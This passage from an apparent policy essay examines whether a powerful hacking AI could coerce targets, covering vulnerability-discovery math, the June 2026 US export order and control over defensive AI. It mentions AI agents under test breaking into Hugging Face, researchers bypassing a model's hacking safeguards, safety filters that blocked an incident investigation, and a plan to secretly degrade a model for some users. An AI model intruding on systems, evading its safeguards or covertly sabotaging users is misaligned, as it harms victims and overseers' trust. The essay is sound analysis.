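The dataset is therefore good evidence that routine hacking between rival states seldom changes policy, but weaker evidence about an explicit ultimatum from an attacker far ahead of everyone else. The United States, which Valeriano and Jensen call the "cyber hegemon", achieved most of the recorded successes, which is slight evidence that a large lead helps. However, the United States also had the world's most powerful military and could impose sanctions, and an AI company would have neither advantage.

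### What the coercer has to lose

An attacker who stays anonymous avoids punishment but has trouble collecting a concession. Gartzke points out that an anonymous demand might come from somebody who had nothing to do with the attack. He expects targets to ignore such demands, or to go back on their word once they have fixed the flaw. A ransomware gang can get around this because its decryption key proves that it is in control, and it can take payment in a form that is hard to trace. Political demands reveal more about who is behind the attack. For example, a demand that the government drop its case against a particular AI company would make that company an obvious suspect.

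Once the authorities have identified a company or a small group, they can arrest its leaders, freeze its accounts and seize its computers. Internet providers can disconnect it, and if it operates from a country that refuses to help, another government might use force. AI companies are unusually exposed to such measures. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes that the most capable AI systems depend on expensive chips from one dominant supplier and on large data centres that need a lot of power and cooling. He adds that governments may be able to shut companies down if necessary. Unlike a ransomware gang, which can work from a country that protects it, an AI company cannot quickly move its data centres to such a country.

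The prospect of retaliation also makes the threat less credible. Once the target has refused for good, carrying out the attack won't win the concession. The holder can still gain a reputation for carrying out its threats, which might help it with other targets. Call the value of that reputation B. If the holder expects retaliation with probability r, and retaliation would cost it L, it does better by attacking only if

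B > r × L.

Suppose a company worth $500 billion believes there is an 80% chance that the government would close it down for carrying out a threat (the figures are invented). Carrying out the threat would make sense only if the company valued its reputation for ruthlessness at more than $400 billion. That reputation is worth almost nothing to a company that plans no further threats, so the target can reasonably expect a bluff. The reputation is worth more if the company plans many threats, but the target then has good reason to expect another demand.

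A threat frightening enough to win a major concession would probably provoke a much stronger response than past cyber operations have. In the Cato Institute data, only 89 of the 272 operations drew a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were of low severity, though governments sometimes answered with sanctions or indictments instead. Most of these operations had limited aims. The attackers were also states that could hit back, and a government can do far more to a company on its own territory than it can to Russia.

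A company might try to deter retaliation by threatening to publish all its exploits if the police arrest anyone. Deterrence is easier than compellence, and a government that was unsure of seizing every copy might hesitate. But the government would also learn that it could not safely leave the company alone, which would give it a reason to strike without warning. The company would also need a person or program to carry out the threat after its leaders were in custody.

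A state with the same capability has less to fear, because it controls its own police and army, and any government that strikes back risks a war. A faction inside a company or government is in a weaker position than either, because the rest of the organisation may be able to cut off its access to the AI.

### What AI changes

Much of the sceptical case dates from when hacking depended on scarce experts. Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis collected 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, and Lohn assessed how each would change as AI improved. He calls his assessments preliminary, and he made them before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

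One of the propositions is that the advantage in cyber conflict comes from using capabilities rather than possessing them. Nuclear missiles can be more effective as a threat than in use, but revealing too much about a cyber capability lets defenders make it useless. Lohn considers this "somewhat overstated". Governments and companies already take account of skilled hacking teams without knowing exactly what tools they have. Defenders assume that a good enough team can break into any system with enough time and effort, and they estimate how many such teams each country has. A reputation for general skill can therefore frighten a target even if the attacker never reveals a specific flaw. In 2026, for example, commentators who heard what Mythos Preview had found elsewhere believed that Anthropic could have broken into almost anything.

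Lohn adds that AI might help targets judge a threat for themselves. A company can't borrow its adversary's human hackers for a test, but it could attack its own systems with the same AI tools as the adversary, or similar ones. If the tools got in, the company would know that the adversary probably could too. The result would be less reliable if the adversary had additional data or expertise, or lacked something important that the company's own testers had.

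This test works best when many people have access to equally good AI. If one actor controls the most powerful system, the target cannot use it. The target could test itself with a weaker model, and if that model got in, the stronger one almost certainly could. The target could then fix those flaws, but it still wouldn't know what else the stronger model might find. If the weaker model failed, the target would have learned little. Lohn acknowledges that if such tests don't clearly show whether a target is vulnerable, the advantage may still come from using capabilities.

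AI does more to weaken the objection that attacks require costly labour. Advanced hacking has needed skilled teams and infrastructure, although Lohn notes that even these usually cost little compared with a military budget. He expects AI to reduce the cost further, unless training the best hacking systems turns out to require huge, expensive datasets. Attackers could also make new tools when they need them instead of maintaining a stockpile. That would make deadlines easier to enforce, since an update that closed one way in would matter less if the attacker could find another before the deadline. Some delays would remain because attackers also need legitimate-looking accounts and identities, which can take time to establish.

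Uncertain success also becomes less of a problem, because an attacker can make more attempts in the same time. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, 20 attempts give an 88 percent chance of at least one success. Lohn points out that more attempts also mean more accidents and more opportunities for defenders to notice. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of hitting the wrong victim or doing far more damage than intended, 20 attempts give a 33 percent chance of at least one such accident, which may start a fight that the coercer only meant to threaten.

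Gartzke's objection about temporary harm weakens somewhat. An attacker that can quickly replace its tools can repeat an attack after each repair. Cyberattacks could also, in principle, poison water supplies or destroy power generators. If AI replaces human operators in critical systems, fewer people will be available to prevent the damage or keep services running during an attack. But AI may also help defenders, especially small organisations that can't afford security experts.

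Powerful hacking AI makes it harder for a coercer to assure its target that conceding will prevent an attack. A hacker with a few valuable exploits can at least hand them over so that the target can fix the flaws, but this offers little assurance if an AI can easily find new flaws.

A coercer also still risks retaliation, although AI might help it hide. Lohn expects AI attacks to leave fewer clues about the people behind them, and an AI could imitate another group's methods to shift the blame onto that group. But AI could also help investigators combine more evidence and identify the attacker in time for the victim to respond, instead of months or years later. Investigators could still look at who had a motive, who owned the computers used in the attack and what the leaders had been saying to each other. The demand itself may also help identify the coercer, since anyone who wants a law changed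 has to say which one.

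## The case that the advantage will spread or be patched away

Any leverage that a powerful hacking AI gave its holder might not last. Rivals could build or download equally good systems, and software owners could fix so many flaws that a hacker would have few left to use. Most people who make these arguments are writing about ordinary hacking, but the arguments matter for coercion too.

### Many attackers instead of one coercer

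The security writer Bruce Schneier regards Mythos Preview as impressive but not unique. He notes in his May 2026 essay *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security) that a model already available to the public had comparable abilities, and that the security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with cheaper models. He expects many attackers to use AI for ransom, spying and sabotage, and many defenders to use it to fix their software. He thinks the short term will be more dangerous, partly because exploiting a flaw seems easier than fixing it. He expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, since AI will also get better at writing secure software.

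A target that expects powerful hacking capabilities to spread soon has little reason to make a major concession to one holder, because others could soon do the same harm. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, quotes a security executive who said that people at Anthropic expected such capabilities to be widely available in 6 to 18 months. A developer writing in APNIC's *The day after the zero-days* (2026) thinks any motivated attacker already has them. The developer found an operating-system flaw that Mythos had found first, using a free program to guide three other models through the search, including one that anyone can download. Repeating a discovery is easier than making one, so this doesn't prove that those models are equal to Mythos.

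Nolan also reports that some security experts and open-source developers think the world would be safer if Anthropic released Mythos to every defender. An incident in July 2026 partly supports them. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SC Media's *Why human-speed defense has failed* reports that when Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack, their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to run a freely available model on its own computers instead.

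In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Schneier and David Lie called for Mythos to be opened to academics and to specialists in fields such as medical devices, though not released in full. They argued that Mythos is probably weakest on unusual software, but that an attacker who knew the field could make up for that weakness, and that Anthropic's 50 or so partners can't supply all the expertise needed to defend such software. They also wanted more data about what the models can do, which they said could be provided without making the models widely available.

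### Whether flaws can run out

Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of Aisle, is hopeful that AI can make important software much safer. In January 2026 the makers of OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, announced 12 new vulnerabilities. Aisle's system had found all of them, as Fort describes in the company's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*. Three of the flaws dated from 1998 to 2000. The system had also caught four problems in new OpenSSL code before the code was released. Fort believes this kind of work favours defenders, but acknowledges that nobody knows how many flaws OpenSSL still has.

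Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET makes a more general version of this argument in WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*. People could never find every flaw in thirty years of software, he writes, but AI might eventually reach "the end of the catalogue". After that, only better models would find new ones. If developers also checked new software with the same AI before releasing it, very few flaws would be left to find. Anscombe admits this may be misplaced optimism.

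So far there is little sign that flaws are running out. Anscombe describes how researchers at Arizona State University used older AI models to find about 300 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. They found about 600 with a better procedure, and about 1,000 after training the models on the properties of known flaws. So when a search stops finding flaws, the code may still contain many that its method can't detect.

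In November 2026, *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) endorsed a social media comment that 3 percent of all critical flaws ever recorded had been found in the previous month. The comment gave no source for the figure. Even if the figure is right, the first months would look the same whether AI was clearing a limited backlog or drawing on a practically endless supply. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) describes a better test. If flaws are getting scarce, developers should fix fewer of them over time, and the gaps between fixes should grow. OpenSSL's count was still rising in January, with 12 new flaws compared with 4 in the previous autumn's release.

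### Why more searching first helps attackers

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. They compare the problem to defending a long border. A small army leaves gaps, and an invader with an equally small army can concentrate its troops at one of them. If both armies grow, the invader can at first send more troops through the gaps, but eventually the defender has enough to cover the whole border.

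In software, the gaps are flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each side finds some of them at random, A for the attacker and D for the defender. The number the attacker can use is then, on average,

A × (N − D) / N.

If there are 100 flaws in total and each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 that the defender missed. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has 9 again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none.

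A coercer may need only one flaw, so the chance of having at least one also matters. Suppose each side finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker finds it and the defender misses it with probability p(1 − p), so the chance that the attacker holds at least one flaw that the defender missed is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^100.

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Average number only the attacker has | Chance of at least one |
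|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 9 | nearly 1 |
| 0.5 | 25 | nearly 1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

If the defender finds 99 percent of the flaws, the attacker still has a 63 percent chance of holding at least one that the defender missed, but only about a 2 percent chance of holding four or more. That difference matters because some attacks need several flaws. Stuxnet, the program that attacked an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero-days in Windows.

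Before AI, attackers and defenders had probably each found only a small share of the flaws in software. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports on a model by Katie Moussouris, a specialist in paying researchers for bug reports. In the model, the overlap between the flaws that the two sides find was 9 percent in young software and 0.8 percent in mature software. An overlap that small implies that both shares are small, if the two sides search independently. Better tools would then make things worse at first and improve them only later.

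### Relaxing the assumptions

The illustration assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe say favours the defender. Suppose the attacker finds 10 flaws and the defender finds 9 of the same ones. The attacker then has 1 it can use, instead of the 9 in the illustration.

There is some evidence that different people find the same flaws. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. However, the internet company Cloudflare found that different models each caught a different share of the bugs in the same target. A holder with a model that nobody else has might therefore find flaws that nobody else can, which would make it the best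 placed to coerce others.

The two sides may also put in unequal effort. An attacker that finds 90 of the 100 flaws while the defender finds 10 can use 81 of them on average. However, the attacker's lead matters much less once defenders can find nearly everything. If they have a 99 percent chance of finding each flaw, even an attacker that finds all 100 has only one left to use on average, though its chance of having at least one is still about 63 percent.

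Unequal effort also makes the dispute over wide release hard to settle. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and people find 10 of them without the best AI and 50 with it. If only defenders have the AI, attackers are left with 5 usable flaws on average. Releasing it to everyone raises that to 25, so restricting access looks much safer. But if attackers already have something just as good, a defender without it faces 45 usable flaws, and release cuts that to 25. Anthropic is therefore right to restrict access unless attackers have already caught up, in which case the open-source advocates are right. In practice the choice is less stark, because when Anthropic's partners fix a browser or an operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits.

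Real programs also keep changing. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that new features and even security fixes can introduce flaws. If a program gains 20 flaws a year and its developers remove half of all its flaws each year, the number left after each year's repairs settles at 20. Even if they remove 90 percent, it settles at about 2. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* describes a possible future in which people have AI write programs on demand and delete them after use. Such programs could be safer if the AI writes good code, but nobody would have spent years finding their flaws.

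Finally, the model treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it, which ignores the patch gap. A patch can even help attackers in the meantime by revealing the flaw. With an AI model's help, Anand turned security patches for React, a widely used tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. A programmer quoted in Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) found that AI agents could locate a flaw even before its patch was public, given only a rough idea of what the flaw was about.

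### Who is left behind

Murphy and Stone argue that the debate about attack and defence leaves out most companies, because it assumes that defenders will invest in defence. The organisations they call *trailing-edge* run old software, employ few security staff and install updates slowly. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

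Even a large company can fail to patch a known flaw everywhere. In March 2017 Equifax, an American credit agency, received a warning about a serious flaw in software it used. Its staff began patching at once but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed in late July. An audit years earlier had recommended that Equifax keep an accurate inventory of its systems and automate its patching, but it hadn't done either.

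Many such organisations have escaped so far because skilled hackers are scarce and have better targets. Suppose that attacking a small firm would earn a gang $5,000 on average (the figures are invented). The gang will leave the firm alone if the attack costs $20,000 in skilled labour, but will attack if AI cuts the cost to $500. Murphy and Stone add that AI will let less skilled people carry out attacks.

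This surge was not yet obvious in the first half of 2026. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI's help, and confirmed that attackers had used only 14 of them. That is about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. But attackers are getting faster, with the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack falling from 120 days to 80. The count also gives little information about flaws that attackers find with AI and keep secret.

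Some equipment will remain vulnerable even if its owner is careful. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan expect defenders to do best with phones, browsers and major internet services, which are easy to update (*What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier on Security, 2026). Cars, electrical transformers and industrial machines are much harder to fix, so they recommend restricting those machines' access to the internet. They think there may be a few years of constant hacks before security improves. Whoever controls a powerful hacking AI might still be able to threaten a region's hospitals or power supply after losing the ability to break into a large bank, and a government would care about those even if its own computers were secure.

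### A short monopoly and many extortionists

The holder of a powerful hacking AI may not need a lasting lead to coerce others. If it expects rivals to catch up within the next year, with every week equally likely, then a one-week deadline carries only about a 2 percent chance that a rival catches up first. A short monopoly would be enough to demand something that the target can't take back, such as a payment or a secret design, though probably not to win a lasting change in the law. The holder could also use its lead to plant footholds that outlast the patches. If it knows that its lead is about to disappear, it has a reason to act soon.

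Once the capability spreads, each attacker has less leverage, but victims may be worse off. Suppose a firm would lose $1 million in an attack, and a single attacker has a 5 percent chance of carrying one out. The expected loss is $50,000, so the firm should pay at most that much to remove the threat. With ten independent attackers, each with the same 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one attack is about 40 percent. If the firm can suffer the loss only once, its expected loss is about $400,000. But paying off one attacker is worth only about $32,000, because the other nine could still attack.

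This makes it harder for anyone to sell protection against future attacks, but it does much less to protect a victim after an attack has begun. A gang that has encrypted a hospital's files may be the only one with the key, no matter how many other gangs there are.

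## The case that the leverage lies in control over access to defensive AI

A firm that faces ten extortionists gains little by paying one of them, but it would gain a lot from a tool that kept all ten out. Some writers therefore think that whoever controls the best defensive AI has the strongest bargaining position. The likely victim is a hospital, company or country that can't protect its computers without a model that someone else can switch off. Whoever controls the model can coerce the victim without threatening to hack it, because other attackers will break in if it loses access.

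### Why more attackers make defence more valuable

The firm in the earlier example would lose $1 million in a successful attack, and each attacker has a 5 percent chance of success. Suppose a defensive AI halves that chance. Against a single attacker, the AI saves the firm $25,000 on average. Against ten, it cuts the chance of at least one successful attack from about 40 percent to 22 percent, which is worth about $178,000. Buying off one attacker becomes less valuable as the number of attackers grows. So as hacking ability spreads, threatening to attack gives less leverage, but being able to withhold defence gives more, as long as equally good defences don't spread too.

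The firm's alternatives matter just as much. If a freely available model would cut each attacker's chance of success to 3 percent, the better model is worth only about $39,000 more than the free one, so the firm should concede no more than that to get it.

Withholding defensive AI also avoids some of the problems that make hacking threats fail. Refusing to supply a service is usually legal, so the holder has less to fear from the police. The target can also be more confident of getting what it pays for, because the holder delivers protection day by day and the target can stop paying if the protection stops. But the holder can still raise its price later. And the target keeps the repairs it has already made after it loses access, so it becomes more exposed only as new flaws appear and attackers improve.

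Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether a holder is using this kind of leverage, because there is nearly always a respectable reason to restrict a model that can find flaws in other people's software. The American government gave such a reason in June 2026, when it cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models.

### The restrictions of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing.

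On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

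Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He required a licence for any export and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor and Glasswing partner, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

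Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. Officials may have had another motive. Tech Policy Press mentions a report that they feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but that report relies on a single source.

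The government relaxed the restrictions in stages, and American defenders got the stronger model, Mythos 5, back first. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a select group of over 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But when the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, including the international ones.

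The order's legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had previously not counted remote use of software as an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to extend its authority to remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein nevertheless thought the government's authority was plausible. The head of the bureau that administers export controls later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A single department could therefore cut off defenders in allied countries in one afternoon.

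### Whether the government wanted something in return

None of these accounts describes a demand on another country. The order covered British and Chinese citizens alike, and it set no conditions that a government could meet to regain access. Compellence requires a demand, so although the restrictions alarmed America's allies, they don't qualify as compellence.

The government's dealings with Anthropic look more like a bargain. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. When the restrictions ended, Anthropic said it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models, share information about misuse quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick cited the company's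 commitments as the basis for lifting the controls and reserved the right to reimpose them.

Still, it's hard to say how much of this was a concession. Anthropic had been working with the government on testing for nearly two years and presented the commitments partly as a continuation of that work. It had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, so officials may have lifted the order because the original problem was fixed. But the company was preparing to go public and had just learned that the government could shut down its best product, so it had good reason to cooperate even without an explicit threat.

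Commentators disagreed about what had happened. Andrea Renda, research director at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that it was "inaugurating an era" of weaponising American AI against traditional allies. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, rejected that reading and argued that the order, whether justified or misguided, should not be seen as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe (Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*). Christakis seems right about the US government's intentions, since an order meant to pressure Europe would probably not have cut off American customers too. But a government planning its defences also has to consider what Washington could do next time.

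### How allies reacted

G7 leaders met in France the following week. Newsday (2026) reported that President Macron welcomed America's recognition that advanced AI could be dangerous, but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He asked the United States not to keep the best models to itself, and warned that American AI companies might lose value if they suddenly cut off access. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

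Others tried to persuade Washington that sharing was in its own interest. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, pointed out that European and American financial systems are connected, so both sides benefit if Europeans can use the best models safely. The National (2026) reported that officials discussed giving broader access to "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, partly so that G7 countries could build better cyber defences.

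The Commission's technology spokesman, Thomas Regnier, challenged anyone to find "a more trusted partner than Europe." The order had come just as the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). Being an ally had not helped the EU, and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, said the episode showed that technological sovereignty, meaning control over the technology a country depends on, "was never abstract".

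### What dependent countries can do

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey start from the fact that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for the most advanced AI (*Sovereign by necessity?*, August 2026). A country without access to the best models would lose much of its defence but be no safer from attack, because attackers may still have downloaded a capable model or misused an ordinary commercial account.

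Their argument draws on work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed how a state at the hub of a global network can gain coercive power by cutting others off. Woodward and Rogoyski think the June order fits this pattern and call it "a chokepoint being closed". They do not claim that Washington asked its allies for anything, but they expect states may have to accept conditions for continued access, such as buying particular products or limiting technological cooperation with China. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits of this kind in a deal for a huge data-centre campus. That is closer to a concession than anything reported from June, though the Emirates wanted American chips and an AI industry rather than help against hackers.

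The danger is also mostly in the future. Woodward and Rogoyski note that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Losing Fable 5 for 18 days disrupted businesses that had built it into their work, but it probably did not make most organisations much easier to hack. The order is therefore much better evidence that a government can withdraw access than that it could win a major concession by doing so.

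Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger when they work together. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that these countries ask for published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access fails. The countries have something to bargain with. For example, the Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines used to make advanced chips, and American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

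But a coalition would be hard to hold together. Bertuzzi reports that European capitals are far from agreeing on how much they would pay to reduce their dependence. If the Netherlands withheld chipmaking machines, ASML would bear much of the cost while every member shared the benefit. The United States could also offer one member an exemption if it left the group. Even a signed guarantee of access might not reassure anyone. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny service in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

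A country could train its own model, but keeping up with the leading ones would be extremely expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and should pass $1 billion by 2027. A group of British firms is building a national model on a computer that draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster used to train a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Even countries that spend heavily often depend on foreign technology. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. Matching older models is much easier, because better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A determined country can therefore match last year's leading models, which may be good enough for routine defence but not against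 an attacker using this year's.

**Downloaded models.** The cheapest protection against being cut off is to keep a copy of a freely available model and the computers to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The best freely available models are still worse at hacking than the best closed ones. On a simulated company network, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed the full attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. But in the earlier example, having even a second-best tool lowered the maximum the firm should concede from $178,000 to $39,000.

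CEPA, a think tank, argues that no country can suddenly ban the use of an open model. That is true of copies people already have, but access to future versions is less certain. In July the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and China could also stop its companies from releasing their best ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the models themselves rather than rely on a website or cloud service, and to practise switching to them. Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, so a ministry would need to buy the hardware as well as store a copy.

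Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will find a way around any single point of control, as they have already begun to do with chip restrictions. This would make the holder's position less secure. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that controls may eventually fail, but reply that a country could suffer real harm in the months or years before they do. They also think that a country with little money would almost certainly get more protection today from basic security than from training a model. Better basic security would also make the country less dependent on the holder, because defensive AI is worth less to an organisation that is already hard to break into.

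### Companies as gatekeepers

Before the June order, Anthropic alone decided who joined Project Glasswing, and it chose mainly makers of widely used software. When the government restored Mythos 5, it instead chose American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A power company in Ohio might do better under the government's criteria, and a European software maker under Anthropic's. In both cases, someone else judged how much the security of an excluded organisation mattered.

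Other users got weaker protection. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block ambiguous requests, including vulnerability searches that might well be defensive. The system passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. A small company looking for flaws in its own code could pay for Fable 5 and still not get the model's full help.

OpenAI similarly limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Mayer Brown describes what appears to be the same launch, without naming the company. According to Mayer Brown, the developer showed its models to the government beforehand, told officials who the first partners were, and called the arrangement a "short-term step" towards wider release within weeks. Even a few weeks can matter to a defender if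 attackers are using other models in the meantime.

A gatekeeper can also weaken a service without withdrawing it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to secretly make the model less useful to people developing competing AI systems. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and soon replaced the plan with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. The plan had nothing to do with cyber defence, but a company could use the same method to give a disfavoured customer a worse search for flaws. The customer might never find out, so this would be sabotage rather than coercion.

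Customers may also reveal their weaknesses to the provider. Anthropic keeps usage records from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. A ministry that asked the model to check its software could leave a list of its flaws on the company's computers. Anthropic has given no sign that it would exploit such a list, but a less scrupulous provider could.

Whoever controls access to defensive AI can also control warnings about flaws, through contracts that restrict what companies with access tell others. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, has objected to such restrictions. If a company with early access finds a flaw that also affects an outsider, and its contract stops it from saying so, the outsider remains exposed without knowing it.

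### Whether the state should hold the switch

The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks conflict between the American government and Anthropic was inevitable. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, he argues that even if Mythos isn't powerful enough to justify the government's reaction, as some people say, a later model will be. He fears companies are building AI that could rival or exceed the power of nation states, and he thinks a state can't be expected to leave that power in private hands.

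Thompson also believes Anthropic's leaders think that only they can be trusted to build such systems, and he cites the plan for secret weakening as evidence that they would alter a model to get their way. Their sincerity worries him more than cynicism would, because people convinced of their own good intentions can justify almost anything.

Thompson's general argument is stronger than his case against Anthropic. Any government would worry about a private firm that could break into its computers, whatever the firm's motives. He also claims that Anthropic's leaders effectively want power "over everything and everyone", but a plan the company quickly abandoned is weak evidence for that. In its statement on the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. It also obeyed an order it considered mistaken.

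Even if Thompson is right, giving the government control would only transfer the leverage to the government. The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that the government will now decide whether a model is too dangerous, although the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. The officials who made that decision in June belonged to an administration already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, and President Trump publicly called the company "radical left" and "woke". The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that safety restrictions can also serve as political leverage over industry, and that countries relying on American AI now know the United States could withhold it at will.

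An American hospital might still be safer with the government in charge. Its staff and patients can vote for a different government, and the hospital can go to court, whereas it has little say in how a private company is run. A French hospital has much less influence over the American government, and either that government or Anthropic can now refuse it access.

Governments that use this leverage often risk losing it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that coercion drives its targets to look for other suppliers, and that repeated coercion makes them leave faster. According to CEPA, European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers, and China offers cheap open models. If enough of them switch, the next American threat to withdraw access will affect fewer customers.

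## How far ahead the leading AI systems are, and for how long

Whoever controls a powerful hacking AI, or the best defensive one, has much more leverage if nobody else has anything as good. Tests published between April and December 2026 suggest that such leads occur but have lasted only weeks or months. The tests cover only models that companies have shown to outsiders.

### What Anthropic found in April

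A small team of Anthropic researchers spent several weeks using Mythos Preview to look for software flaws before the company announced the model on 7 April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes their simple method. They put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet and asked the model, in one paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws and, if it found one, wrote a report with a demonstration. Many copies worked in parallel on different files so that they would not all find the same flaw. Another copy then filtered out the trivial reports.

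Mythos Preview found zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser, and built exploits for them. Engineers with no security training asked it to build an exploit overnight and had a working one in the morning. It also found a flaw in the kind of program that cloud providers use to keep their customers' systems apart, but couldn't build a working exploit for it.

The clearest comparison of Mythos Preview with an earlier model used Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the experiment. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that confines hostile code, so these exploits alone would not have let an attacker take over a user's computer. But in another case, Mythos Preview combined four flaws into an attack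 that escaped a browser's sandbox.

The model's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically to hack. Every leading AI company is pursuing the same improvements, so there was little reason to expect Anthropic to remain the only company with this ability.

Outsiders could check only a small part of this in April. Software makers had not yet patched most of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details and published hashes, which are short codes computed from its secret documents. Once Anthropic publishes a document, readers can use the hash to confirm that the company had it in April, but until then they can't verify what it contains. Anthropic also hired security contractors, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of them. The claim that the model had found thousands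 of serious flaws rests partly on extrapolating from that sample.

### How large the lead was

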